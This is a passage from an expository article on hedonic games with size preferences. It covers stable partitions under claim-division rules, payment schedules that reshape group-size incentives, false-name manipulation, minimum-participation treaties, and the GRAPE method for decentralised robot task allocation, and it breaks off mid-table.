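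Castañeda Álvarez also considers rules between equal and proportional division. Under these rules, an agent's preferred group size need not steadily rise or fall with ability, so agents in the middle of the ability range may want larger or smaller groups than those at either end.

### Claims, minimum sizes and three researchers

*Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (Gallo and Klaus, 2024) studies groups with unequal members and a minimum size. One example is researchers who apply for grants in groups. Each researcher has a claim, such as the cost of a project. A group below the minimum size receives nothing, and any other group receives a fixed fraction of its members' combined claims.

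In their example, three researchers have claims of 2, 6 and 22, the minimum group size is two, and a group receives half of its members' total claims, which they divide among themselves. Under equal awards, each member gets the same amount, but never more than their claim. Under equal losses, each member falls short of their claim by the same amount, but never gets less than zero. The table adds proportional division for comparison and lists the payoffs in order of claim.

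| Group | Funding | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 2 and 6 | 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Claims 2 and 22 | 12 | 1, 11 | 2, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Claims 6 and 22 | 14 | 3, 11 | 6, 8 | 0, 14 |
| All three | 15 | 1, 3, 11 | 2, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 15 |

Under proportional division, each researcher's payoff depends only on the group's size, and it is half of their claim in any group of two or three. Under equal awards, the researcher with the largest claim gets 10 or 8 in a pair, depending on the partner. Among the funded groups, this researcher likes the group of three least under equal awards and most under equal losses. The division rule can therefore reverse a person's view of large groups even when each group's funding stays the same.

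Gallo and Klaus prove that stable groups mostly have the minimum size, or else divide their funding proportionally. Their theorem covers continuous division rules with two further properties. Everyone gets more when there is more money to divide. And if some members leave with their shares, applying the rule to the remaining money gives the others the same shares as before.

To see why the result holds, suppose a group is larger than the minimum size, k, and its members do not all get the same fraction of their claims. The k members who get the lowest fractions together receive less than half of their combined claims. If they left to form their own group, they would receive exactly half, and each of them could gain from the extra money. The original group is therefore not stable. In a stable partition, fewer than k people are in groups below the minimum size, since k or more of them could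 form a group that qualifies for funding.

Equal awards lack the first property, because a researcher whose claim is already met in full gains nothing from extra money. All three researchers can therefore form a stable group, with payoffs of 2, 6 and 7. The third would rather be in a pair, but the other two already receive their full claims, so they have no reason to leave.

### Which division rules keep groups together

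Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, shows that if preferences can vary enough across situations, a core stable partition exists in every situation exactly when preferences are always pairwise-aligned. Preferences are pairwise-aligned when any two agents rank the coalitions that contain both of them in the same way.

Equal and proportional division both satisfy this condition, and so does Nash bargaining, in which the members choose the division that maximises the product of their utilities. Suppose agent i's utility from receiving y is y raised to the power aᵢ, where a lower power means that extra money matters less to someone who already has some. Agent i then receives aᵢ times the group's reward divided by the sum of all its members' powers. In every group that contains both agents i and j, their payoffs are in the ratio aᵢ to aⱼ, so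 they agree on which of those groups are better.

Nash bargaining produces size preferences only if all agents have the same power, because otherwise an agent's payoff also depends on its partners' power. In a pair, an agent with power 1 gets half the reward if its partner also has power 1, but a quarter if its partner has power 3.

Other reasonable ways to divide a reward can leave a game with no core stable partition. *Essays on Economic Design and Coalition Formation* gives two examples, the Shapley and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The Shapley solution pays each member the average of what they would add over all the orders in which the group could assemble. When rewards depend only on size, this average is the same for every member, so the solution divides the reward equally and a core stable partition exists. Under the Shapley solution, a game can lack such a partition only when members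 differ.

For size preferences, pairwise alignment is a much stronger requirement than single-peakedness. Two agents can share a coalition of any size from two up, so they must rank all these sizes in the same order and can differ only in where they rank being alone. The swimmers with peaks at 8, 5 and 3 violate this condition, as do Yara and the six others who had no core stable partition. A particular profile that is not pairwise-aligned can still have a core stable partition, because Pycia's result concerns guarantees that hold in every situation.

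### When effort depends on group size

In the examples so far, a group's reward didn't depend on how hard its members chose to work. Under equal division, a member who works harder gets only a fraction of the extra output, and this fraction shrinks as the group grows. Equal sharing is still the most common way for partnerships to divide profits. Bartling and von Siemens (2010) offer an explanation in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*. They show that if partners dislike inequality, equal sharing gives them the strongest incentives to work, though the same dislike can make partnerships inefficiently small.

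Weaker incentives can be useful when people would otherwise work too much. Fishers on a shared lake are an example, because each one's effort reduces the others' catch. Suppose six fishers each pay 1 for every hour on the water, and an hour yields 4 − X/100, where X is the total hours all six fish. They divide into groups of equal size, each group shares its catch equally, and each fisher chooses the number of hours that is best for them given what the others do.

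| Group size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 257 | 150 | 67 | 0 |
| Payoff per fisher | 18.4 | 37.5 | 25.9 | 0 |

Fishers who work alone overfish. In pairs, each fisher keeps only half of the catch from an extra hour, which happens to reduce total fishing time to the best level, 150 hours. In groups of three they fish too little, and in a group of six nobody fishes, because an extra hour brings a fisher at most 4/6, less than it costs. Preferences over the four possible sizes are single-peaked at 2. Each fisher's payoff also depends on what the other groups do, so this is a choice of one common size and not a hedonic game.

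*Size Matters (in Output-Sharing Groups)* (Cherry, Salant and Uler, 2010) tested this idea in an experiment where participants voted on how many output-sharing groups to form. In most cases they chose the number that was best for everyone, and inefficiency fell by 50% to 71%. Even when the groups were the wrong size, participants' efforts were closer to the social optimum than pure selfishness would predict. Real payoffs may therefore fall less steeply on either side of the best size than the fishing example suggests.

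### The sizes people prefer

The best-known figure for an ideal team size is 4.6 people. According to CNN Money's *The power of number 4.6* (2006), the psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Neil Vidmar had teams of different sizes carry out several tasks in 1970. They calculated the figure from how strongly participants agreed that their group was too small for the task, and how strongly they agreed that it was too large. CNN Money also reports that Steiner found productivity peaking at about five members, and that Hackman did not let students form project groups of more than six.

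The figure is an average over people who each judged only the group they were in, so it is weak evidence of how any individual ranks different sizes. If half of a population liked pairs best and the other half liked groups of seven, complaints that a group was too small would also balance complaints that it was too large at sizes in between, even though these were nobody's favourite. Testing for single-peaked preferences would require asking each person to rank several sizes.

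Laboratory experiments have tested how people respond when a designer changes the payoffs. Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, placed participants in societies of nine, which started as three groups of three. In each period, everyone received 25 tokens to keep or contribute to the group. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by a factor that depended on group size and divided the result equally among the members. In one version the factor kept rising with size, and in the other it stopped rising at size four. If everyone contributed everything, each member earned the following number of tokens.

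| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising factor | 25 | 33.1 | 36.4 | 40 | 44 | 48.4 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 64.4 |
| Capped factor | 25 | 33.1 | 36.4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Payoffs peak at a group size of nine with the rising factor and plateau from four to nine with the cap. Every three periods, participants could leave their group or vote to expel members, and groups could merge if at least 60% of the members of each group agreed.

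The payoffs had a large effect on group size. With the rising factor, at least one group of five or more formed in 54 of 56 cases, and all nine people formed a single group in 13. With the cap, a group of five or more formed in only 17 of 48 cases, and the most common division was into groups of two, three and four. Only 43% of groups of four or more kept all their members until the next round under the cap, compared with 78% when the factor kept rising.

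If participants had cared only about the tokens in the table, they would have been indifferent between groups of four and groups of nine under the cap. One possible reason for the smaller groups is that each token a person contributed returned 0.40 to that person in a group of four but only 0.18 in a group of nine, so free-riding was more tempting in large groups. Participants also paid close attention to what others contributed and expelled only people who had contributed less than their group's average, so the final sizes reflect judgements about particular people as well as about group size. Yet even under the cap, participants were more willing to merge with a larger group than with a smaller one that contributed as much.

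The rules for entering and leaving groups matter too. In *Coming and going*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) studied a public good that becomes congested, so a group can have too many members. According to *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, a survey of 62 papers by Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), the game lasted 20 periods, and participants could ask to change groups at the start of each one. Depending on the rule, they could move freely, needed a majority of the new group to let them in, or needed a majority of their old group to let them go.

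When newcomers needed approval, people contributed more and groups came closer to the optimal size. Without such a rule, groups grew larger than was best for their members. This fits the theory of individual stability, in which members can refuse newcomers who would push the group past its best size. However, the optimal size varied with how much the members contributed.

In an earlier experiment with twelve participants, the same three economists used a public good that never became congested, so one large group would have been best. Requiring approval for newcomers again raised contributions, but it kept groups small and reduced average earnings. The participants seem to have refused low contributors even when admitting them would have made the group more productive.

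A 2016 experiment by Andrea Robbett, which Guido and colleagues also describe, separates the effect of congestion from dislike of free-riders. Some participants benefited more from the public good than others and tended to contribute more. These participants repeatedly moved away from low contributors, whose presence reduced their payoffs in only one of the game's two versions. Congestion explained only about half of the movement between groups.

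## Adding payments to remove valleys or move the peak

A designer can remove a valley by paying or charging people according to the size of their group. An agent with money payoffs u(s) then ranks sizes by u(s) + t(s), where t(s) is the payment to each member of a group of size s (negative for a charge).

Suppose the designer wants this ranking to be single-peaked with its peak at a target size g. The first differences of u(s) + t(s) must then be positive below g and negative from g on:

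d(s) + t(s + 1) − t(s) > 0 for every s below g

d(s) + t(s + 1) − t(s) < 0 for every s from g on

With each step up in coalition size, the payment t(s) must rise by more than any fall in the payoff until the target is reached, and then fall by more than any rise in the payoff. Each step sets only one bound on the change in payment, so a suitable schedule always exists. Adding the same amount to t(s) at every size leaves the ranking of sizes unchanged, though it affects who pays whom.

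The designer can charge each member an amount M for every member by which the group is above or below the target size g. If M is larger than the biggest one-step change in any agent's original payoff, each agent's total payoff rises with every new member up to g and falls with every one after that. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the one-step changes, not the original payoffs themselves. But the charge is often much higher than necessary, because only falls in payoff below the target and rises above it need correcting.

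### Five ways to remove one valley

Suppose tennis players have payoffs of 0, 6, 3, 8 and 2 in groups of one to five. Two can play singles and four can play doubles, but in a group of three somebody has to wait. The first differences are +6, −3, +5 and −6, so there is a valley at three. To remove it and keep the peak at four, the payment must rise by more than 3 between sizes two and three. The other steps already have the right signs. Each of these schedules works:

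| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Pay 3.5 in groups of three or more | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Charge 3.5 in groups of one or two | −3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Pay 3.5 in groups of three only | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Charge 3.5 in pairs only | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Charge 6.5 per member of distance from four | −19.5 | −7 | −3.5 | 8 | −4.5 |

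The first two schedules differ by 3.5 at every size, so they produce the same ranking. The first costs the tennis club 14 for each group of four. The second costs nothing if a group of four forms, but it makes staying alone worse. Changing the payment at a single size avoids both problems. The distance charge uses an M just above the largest one-step change, which is 6. Here any M above 3 would be enough.

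Players already like groups of four best, but the valley can stop them from forming one. If four players start as two pairs, anyone who switches pairs creates a group of three, and their payoff drops from 6 to 3. If the club offers each player in a group of three an extra 3.5, one player gains by switching, and the partner left behind then joins too. The club pays nothing if payments are due only after the group of four has formed.

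Moving the peak to three requires larger changes in the payment, which must rise by more than 3 between groups of two and three and fall by more than 5 between groups of three and four. A bonus of 5.5 per player in groups of three gives payoffs of 0, 6, 8.5, 8 and 2 for sizes one to five, but costs the club 16.5 per group. Charging each player 3.5 in pairs and 5.5 in groups of four gives 0, 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. This costs the club nothing, but a player in a group of three gets 3 instead of the 8.5 they would get under the bonus.

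Since everyone faces the same payment schedule, removing one player's valley can move another's peak. Suppose Nils prefers singles and has payoffs of 0, 6, 5, 4 and 3 for sizes one to five. His peak stays at two only if the payment rises by less than 1 between sizes two and three, but the other players keep their peak at four and lose the valley below it only if the payment rises by more than 3. The club therefore cannot remove the valley and leave everyone's favourite size unchanged, though it can give everyone a peak at two by charging 5.5 in groups of four or more.

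### Promises and balanced budgets

Charges require the power to collect them. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) considers an outside party that cannot collect charges or forbid actions, and can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does. The bonus for groups of three is such a promise, and the club pays nothing if the players end up in fours. The players must still trust the club to pay, because a player who switches pairs is worse off if the partner doesn't follow and the club doesn't pay.

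*Game Implementation* (2022) describes the general problem as finding payment promises that leave no player wanting to choose an undesired strategy. This problem is NP-hard even with two players. When the designer knows the payoffs, payments based on coalition size are much easier to find, because each step of the schedule has its own bound.

A designer may also want payments to add up to zero, so that charges on some agents fund the bonuses of others. If this must hold in every partition, every payment based only on coalition size must be zero. When all n agents are alone, the total is n × t(1), so t(1) must be zero. When s agents form a group and the rest are alone, the total is then s × t(s), so t(s) must be zero.

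With payments by size, all members of a group receive the same amount, so when everyone is in one group, nobody is left to fund a bonus. This problem does not arise when rewards depend on rank, because contestants in different places can receive different amounts. In *Preferences over Rankings and How to Control Them*, Faella and Sauro (2020) choose rewards that give contestants particular kinds of preferences over the final ranking, even when the rewards must split a fixed jackpot.

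Avoiding a deficit is easier than balancing the budget exactly. If the payment is zero at the target and negative or zero elsewhere, the designer never loses money and collects a surplus from groups of other sizes. Sharing this surplus among the agents would weaken the incentive, because they would get back part of what they had paid.

### The right to stay out

People may be able to avoid a charge by refusing to take part. If the tennis club cannot charge players who stay alone, the 3.5 charge on groups of one or two applies only to pairs, and it still works. The distance charge fails because the payoffs become 0, −7, −3.5, 8 and −4.5, with a valley at two.

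When all agents have the same payoffs and prefer the target size to being alone, the designer can leave payoffs at size one and at the target unchanged. The designer only needs to adjust payoffs at the sizes in between so that they rise steadily, and to charge for larger groups where necessary. This may not be possible when agents differ, as in the following example with a target of three.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 |
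|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Pete | 0 | −4 | 2 |

Pete and Olga both prefer a group of three to being alone. But Pete's payoff falls by 4 between sizes one and two, and Olga's falls by 4 between sizes two and three, so the payment must rise by more than 4 at each step. If the designer cannot charge people who stay alone, each member of a group of three must receive more than 8.

The designer could avoid this expense by letting people commit to a group of three together, so that nobody has to join a pair first. Olga and Pete would both accept the offer without payment if pairs were not available.

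### When crowding costs are private

The designer can use the distance charge without knowing anyone's exact payoffs, but still has to choose the target. The best target may depend on how much people dislike crowding, which they may misreport.

*Strategy-Proof Club Formation with Indivisible Club Facilities* (Dutta, Kar and Weymark, 2020) studies people who divide into clubs, each of which pays for its own facility. It proves that if crowding costs can vary continuously, no strategy-proof rule always minimises the total cost of facilities and crowding.

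1. Sharing one facility is cheapest if the two people's crowding costs add up to less than 100.
2. As long as they share, their contributions cannot depend on their reports. Otherwise, one of them could lower their contribution by misreporting.
3. One of them, say Rita, therefore always pays at least 50. If sharing bothers her by 60 and doesn't bother the other person at all, it costs her at least 110 in total.
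4. If Rita claims that sharing bothers her by more than 100, the rule must give each person a separate facility. She then pays only 100, so she gains by lying.

By a similar argument, no strategy-proof rule is always efficient while leaving everyone at least as well off as they would be in a club of one.

These results do not apply when people tolerate up to some number of companions and strongly object to more. Dutta and colleagues assume that crowding costs a person nothing up to this limit and more than a facility would cost beyond it. They find the divisions into clubs with the lowest total cost, then let people choose among these divisions in a fixed order. Each club's members share the cost of their facility equally. Nobody gains by understating their limit, because it can only lead to a smaller club and a larger share of the cost. Overstating it doesn't help either, because the crowding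 could cost more than having a facility alone.

Outside money can also help. Mazorra's *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) compares ways to fund a facility that never gets crowded but from which people can be excluded. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the group builds the facility if the reported values add up to more than its cost. Each person pays only the amount by which the others' reported values fall short of the cost. If the cost is 100 and two people value the facility at 80 and 70, they pay 30 and 20, and outside money must cover the remaining 50. People have no reason to lie, because their own report affects whether the group builds the facility but not what they pay for it.

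The Shapley value mechanism needs no outside money. It finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. But it can fail to fund worthwhile projects. A facility that costs 100 is worth building if two people value it at 90 and 40, but the second person won't pay 50 and the first won't pay 100.

### Secret side payments

Agents can undo a designer's payments by making private deals. Suppose the tennis club pays a bonus of 5.5 in groups of three, and three players have formed one, leaving a fourth alone. Each of the three gets 8.5 and would get only 8 if the fourth joined, so they refuse. But the fourth would gain 8 by joining and can offer each of them 1. All four are then better off, with payoffs of 9 for the original members and 5 for the newcomer.

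A designer who expects such deals has to compare total payoffs. Four players together get 32. If each member of a group of three gets a bonus of x, that group and the person left alone get a total of 3 × (3 + x). The bonus must therefore be more than 7.67, whereas 5 would be enough without side payments. The larger bonus costs the club at least 23 per group, but it works even if the club never learns about the deals.

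### Invented and hidden members

Payments that depend on group size also give players a reason to lie about how many they are. If the club pays 3.5 to each member of a group of three, a pair can register a third player who never comes. The two split the 10.5 bonus, and each gets an extra 5.25. Their payoff rises to 11.25 each, more than they would get in a real group of four. If the club pays 5.5 per member, a group of four can hide one player and share a bonus of 16.5, for a payoff of about 12.1 each. A charge on pairs is less risky for the club, because a pair that invents a third player avoids the charge but receives no money.

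Such lies are especially hard to detect online. In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005) consider a project that is worth 1 and requires three skills. One agent has one skill and another has the other two. If equally necessary agents get equal shares, each receives 1/2. But if the second agent pretends to be two people with one skill each, three agents appear necessary and each is given 1/3, so the second agent collects 2/3. Yokoo and colleagues use this example to prove that no rule can reward equally necessary agents equally, pay out the full value and remove every incentive to use false names.

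Mazorra shows that false names can be even more damaging to the VCG mechanism. Suppose a facility costs 100 and two people each value it at 33, so it isn't worth building. If one of them invents two members who each report a value of 100, the mechanism builds the facility and charges nobody. The Shapley value mechanism is also vulnerable, but a false name sometimes does some good there. In the example with values of 90 and 40, the first person can invent a third member, which lowers the equal share to 33.3. The second person accepts that share, the first pays 66.7 under two names, and both gain.

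To compare mechanisms, Mazorra adds the facility's cost to the value lost by anyone without access. With 100 people, the total under the Shapley value mechanism is at most about 5.2 times the lowest possible, even when people use false names and choose sensible strategies. Under mild conditions, any deterministic rule that treats everyone alike, never runs a deficit and leaves no reason to lie or use false names has a worst case of at least 50.5 times the lowest possible total. A rule that tolerates some false names may therefore be better than one that nobody can exploit.

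The designer can instead make false names expensive. A deposit or an identity check would stop the tennis pair if it cost more than the 10.5 they could gain. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) models such costs and also describes games in which false names are useless even when they are free. In these games, people share a reward in proportion to their contributions, and the reward depends only on the total contributed.

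This suggests counting something harder to fake than names. If each real member of a work group supplies ten hours, a bonus based on total hours has the same effect as a payment based on group size. Splitting one person's hours between two names changes neither the total nor that person's share. But people might work more or fewer hours to reach the total with the best bonus. Yokoo and colleagues find a similar problem when they divide rewards among skills instead of agents: false names no longer help, but an agent can sometimes gain by hiding a skill.

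It is also difficult to prevent invented and merged identities at the same time. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) proves that no non-trivial rule for sharing rebates can treat participants symmetrically and resist both.

### Hard caps and minimum sizes

A designer can also forbid some sizes instead of changing their payoffs. For the tennis players, a minimum size of three leaves payoffs of 3, 8 and 2, which are single-peaked with a peak at four. The rule requires no money, and nobody can pay to get around it.

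A minimum group size works badly for some numbers of players. With five players and a minimum of three, everyone must be in one group, where each gets 2. If the club charges pairs instead, four can play doubles and get 8 each, while the fifth stays alone. If the club adds a maximum of four to the minimum of three, five players can't be divided into permitted groups.

Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, give a simple test for whether people can be divided into groups of at least a and at most b members. The largest possible number of groups is the number of people divided by a, rounded down. A permitted division exists exactly when that many groups of size b have room for everyone. Eight people cannot form groups of five to seven, because they can form only one group, which holds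 at most seven. Expeditions for the Duke of Edinburgh's Award use groups of four to seven, which work for any number of people from four up.

A minimum size also takes away the option of being alone, so a partition can be stable even if some agents would rather be by themselves. An agent may also leave a group that is already at the minimum, making it too small. Bullinger and colleagues study this problem in games where agents care about who is in their group. If such departures are allowed, there may be no stable partition, even when every move needs the consent of both the old group and the new one. If they are forbidden and both groups must still consent to every move, a stable partition exists whenever a permitted partition does.

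### Treaties with a minimum number of members

Payments based on one's own group may not be enough when the group also affects outsiders. Suppose ten countries can join a treaty to reduce pollution. Each member's reduction costs it 3.5 and gives every country, including non-members, a benefit of 1. A member of a treaty with s countries gets s − 3.5, so members always want the treaty to be larger. But a country that leaves loses 1 in benefits and saves 3.5 in costs, so no country wants to be a member. Paying each member more than 2.5 would solve this, but someone would have to fund the payments.

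A minimum-participation rule can help without any payments. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if at least six countries join. If exactly six join, each gets 2.5 and none wants to leave, because leaving would end the treaty and reduce that country's payoff to 0. The other four countries get 6 each without reducing their pollution. With a minimum of ten, all ten countries can get 6.5 each, but any one can block the treaty.

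In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let countries choose the minimum number of signatories before they decide whether to sign and set their environmental policies. They find that a treaty among only some countries can form, and that the minimum keeps it stable. Even countries that do not plan to sign may agree to such a rule. In the example, the four outsiders get 6 with a minimum of six and nothing without a treaty.

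The United Nations treaty on marine biodiversity in the high seas needed 60 ratifications to take effect. According to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025), countries adopted it in June 2023 after nearly two decades of negotiations, and Morocco and Sierra Leone became the 60th and 61st parties in September 2025. United Nations University reports that it entered into force on 17 January 2026. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes minimum-participation rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. A state that ratifies early has no obligations under the treaty until enough others have joined.

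Countries differ in size and interests, which makes it harder to agree on a minimum membership. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find that countries may choose a minimum that lets at least one of them free-ride, even when full participation would be efficient. Delegates to climate negotiations also disagree about the best minimum. In a survey reported in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large minimum memberships.

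Some treaties therefore set conditions on which countries join, as well as how many. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol required 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Small countries, however many joined, could not bring it into force without some of the large polluters.

In laboratory tests, minimum-participation rules worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some participants to join, participants often blocked agreements that would have benefited everyone but let non-members free-ride.

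## A designed case in robot team formation

A designer needs money for bonuses or the power to collect charges to change people's payoffs, but can write robots' payoffs directly into their software. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017) do this in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* so that large groups of simple robots divide themselves among several tasks. Their method, GRAPE (Group Agent Partitioning and Placing Event), has no central planner. Each robot chooses a task by comparing payoffs that depend on the task and on how many robots are doing it. A robot "prefers" one option to another if its payoff formula gives the first a higher number.

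### Choosing an activity and a group size

GRAPE builds on the model in *Group Activity Selection Problem*, by Darmann, Elkind and colleagues. In their example, people at a workshop have a free afternoon and can go on a hike or a bus trip, play table tennis or do nothing. Each passenger pays less for the bus if more people take it, but each player gets less time at the only table if more people play. People therefore rank pairs of an activity and a number of participants, such as "table tennis with four" or "the bus with twenty". If there is only one kind of activity and any number of groups can do it, only size matters, and the model becomes a hedonic game with size preferences.

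When one person wants to do an activity alone and another wants company, as with Ravi and Lena, there may be no Nash stable assignment. Darmann and colleagues prove that if people only accept or reject each pair of activity and group size, a stable assignment exists whenever everyone agrees, for each activity, on whether more company is better or worse.

With full rankings, this agreement no longer guarantees a Nash stable assignment. Andreas Darmann proved that one always exists if everyone prefers fewer companions at every activity, but may not exist if everyone prefers more. In the following example, adapted from Darmann and Lang's *Group Activity Selection Problems* (2017), six people all prefer larger groups and would rather do nothing than anything not listed.

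| | Best | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | bus, 3 or more | hike, any number |
| Person 2 | hike, 2 or more | |
| Person 3 | boat, 3 or more | bus, any number |
| Person 4 | bus, 2 or more | |
| Person 5 | hike, 3 or more | boat, any number |
| Person 6 | boat, 2 or more | |

Person 1 always does something, since even hiking alone is better than nothing. If person 1 hikes, persons 2 and 5 join. Person 3 then has too few companions for the boat and takes the bus, and person 4 joins. But then person 1 would rather be the third passenger on the bus. If person 1 takes the bus, persons 3 and 4 must be on it too. Person 5 then takes the boat and person 6 joins, so person 3 would rather be the third on the boat.

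### Single-peaked at one

Jang and colleagues call a robot's preferences single-peaked at one if, on every task, its payoff never rises when more robots join. If u(t, p) is its payoff from doing task t in a team of p robots, including itself, then

u(t, p) ≥ u(t, q) whenever p is smaller than q

The condition applies only to comparisons between team sizes for the same task, so a robot may still prefer sharing a nearby task with two others to doing a distant one alone. Different robots can also have different payoffs, so the method could combine robots from several organisations. Jang and colleagues argue that the condition is often realistic, because robots get in each other's way and compete for shared resources.

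In a hedonic game with size preferences, agents who all like small groups best would stay alone. The robots cannot all work alone because each task exists only once, and 160 robots may have only ten tasks to choose from. They therefore form teams, even though none of them benefits from having teammates.

### The newcomer argument

To prove that a Nash stable assignment exists, Jang and colleagues add the robots one at a time.

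1. Suppose the robots present so far have a stable assignment. A newcomer joins the task that is best for it, so this task has one robot more than before.
2. Robots on other tasks still have no reason to move, because the crowded task has become no more attractive. A robot on the crowded task may now gain by leaving. If one leaves, the task is back to its earlier size and the rest of the team has no reason to move.
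3. The robot that left joins its best task, where the same thing may happen again.
4. No robot moves twice. When a robot chose its task, its own arrival made it one larger than before. If another robot joins later, every task has the same number of robots as just after that choice, so staying is still best.

With k robots, including the newcomer, the assignment is therefore stable again after at most k moves. Adding all n robots one at a time takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves, or 12,880 for 160 robots. The argument fails for people who like larger groups, because a newcomer can attract others from elsewhere, as the third passenger on the bus would.

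### What happens when all robots start together

In practice, all the robots take part from the start. Each keeps its own copy of the assignment, with a count of the changes so far and a random number. It sends these to its neighbours and adopts the copy with the most changes, using the random numbers to break ties. It then checks whether it would gain by moving. As long as messages can travel between any two robots, directly or through others, one copy eventually replaces the rest.

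Nash stability suits this procedure because a robot only has to announce its moves, without asking permission. No robot needs to know another's payoffs.

Jang and colleagues apply the bound of n(n + 1)/2 to this procedure too, but the newcomer argument does not cover every order in which the robots might move. In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) had already proved that a stable assignment exists when payoffs fall with the number of users. He also showed that players who always make their best move can repeat the same series of assignments forever without reaching a stable one.

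Robots can keep switching tasks forever even when each robot's preferences are single-peaked at a coalition size of one. Three robots and three tasks are enough for this to happen. Robot 1 likes task A alone best, then B alone, then B with one other robot, then A with one other. Robot 2 has the same ranking with B and C in place of A and B, and robot 3 has it with C and A. Each robot ranks all other options lower. The following moves can then repeat.

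| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | C | robot 2 joins robot 3 on C |
| B | C | C | robot 1 moves to A |
| A | C | C | robot 3 joins robot 1 on A |
| A | C | A | robot 2 moves to B |
| A | B | A | robot 1 joins robot 2 on B |
| B | B | A | robot 3 moves to C |

The bound for three robots is six moves, but after six moves they are back where they began. At every point in the cycle, a second robot could also gain by moving, and its move would lead directly to a stable assignment. Milchtaich proved that some sequence of best moves always leads to a stable assignment, so robots that move in random order will eventually reach one, though they may need more moves than the bound allows.

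### A team reward that peaks at 15

Jang and colleagues test their method with a reward that is highest when a team has the size the designer wants. If that size is d and the highest reward is R, a team of p robots earns

r(p) = R × (p/d) × e^(1 − p/d)

The robots divide this equally, and each subtracts its own travel cost. With R = 60 and d = 15, the amounts before travel costs are as follows.

| Robots in the team | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
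|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's reward | 10.2 | 39.0 | 55.8 | 60 | 57.3 | 44.1 |
| Each robot's share | 10.2 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The team's reward is highest with 15 robots, so that size is best for the designer, but each robot's share is highest when it works alone. The second robot adds only 8.9, less than the first one's 10.2, so the share falls as soon as it joins. Each further robot reduces the share by about 6.4%.

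The robots can still end up in teams of the desired size, because they compare one crowded task with another. Suppose there are 25 robots and a second task with R = 40 and d = 10. If 15 robots do the first task and ten do the second, every robot gets 4. A robot that switched would make its new team too large and get less. If the split were 16 and nine, a robot on the first task would get 3.7 and could get 4 by switching. Without travel costs, 15 and ten is the only stable split.

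This works because both tasks offer 4 per robot at their desired sizes, and these sizes add up to the number of robots. Jang and colleagues meet both conditions in their simulations, apart from rounding, by setting desired sizes in proportion to rewards. With too many robots, the reward formula alone does not keep teams at the desired size. If 60 robots can join only the first task, all of them do, because a share of 0.2 is better than the zero they get for doing nothing.

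A designer can also directly adjust the robots' preference against sharing tasks. Space Simulator's *GRAPE* describes a version of the method with a "social inhibition factor", a penalty for sharing a task. This version is meant to spread robots out when there are more tasks than robots, such as ten robots and 100 tasks. Even with a high penalty, robots may share a task if few other tasks are nearby.

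### At least half of the best total

A stable assignment does not always have the highest total payoff. Jang and colleagues prove that its total is at least 50% of the maximum if preferences are single-peaked at one and no team's total payoff falls when another robot joins.

The proof starts with a stable assignment and, for each robot that has a different task in the best assignment, adds a copy of the robot to that task. Every task now has at least the robots it has in the best assignment, so the new total is at least as high as the best one. The original robots get no more than before, because their teams have not shrunk. Each copy gets at most what its original would get if it alone switched to that task, which is no more than the original already gets, because the assignment is stable. The new total, and therefore the best total, is at most twice the stable one.

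Total payoffs can come close to this limit. Suppose ten robots share a task that pays 10 in total, however many robots do it, and nine other tasks pay 0.9 each. Each robot gets 1, so none gains by switching. The total is 10, but it would be 18.1 if nine robots each took a different one of the other tasks.

The peaked reward violates the second condition, because the team's total falls once it has more than 15 members. If 60 robots join one such task, they earn about 12 in total, whereas 15 robots could earn 60. For cases like this, Jang and colleagues give a formula for a lower bound, based on the robots' payoffs and the stable assignment they reached.

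### Artificial payoffs for minimum team sizes

Some tasks need a minimum number of robots. The payoff is zero for smaller teams and rises when the team reaches the minimum, so preferences are no longer single-peaked at a team size of one. Robots might never start such a task, since the first to join would get nothing.

Jang and colleagues solve this by replacing the payoffs for all team sizes up to and including the minimum with artificial ones. The new payoffs must never rise with team size, and they must be high enough that every robot prefers any team at or below its minimum size to any team above its minimum size. For example, suppose a task needs five robots, and no robot can get more than 10 from any other task.

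| Robots on the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
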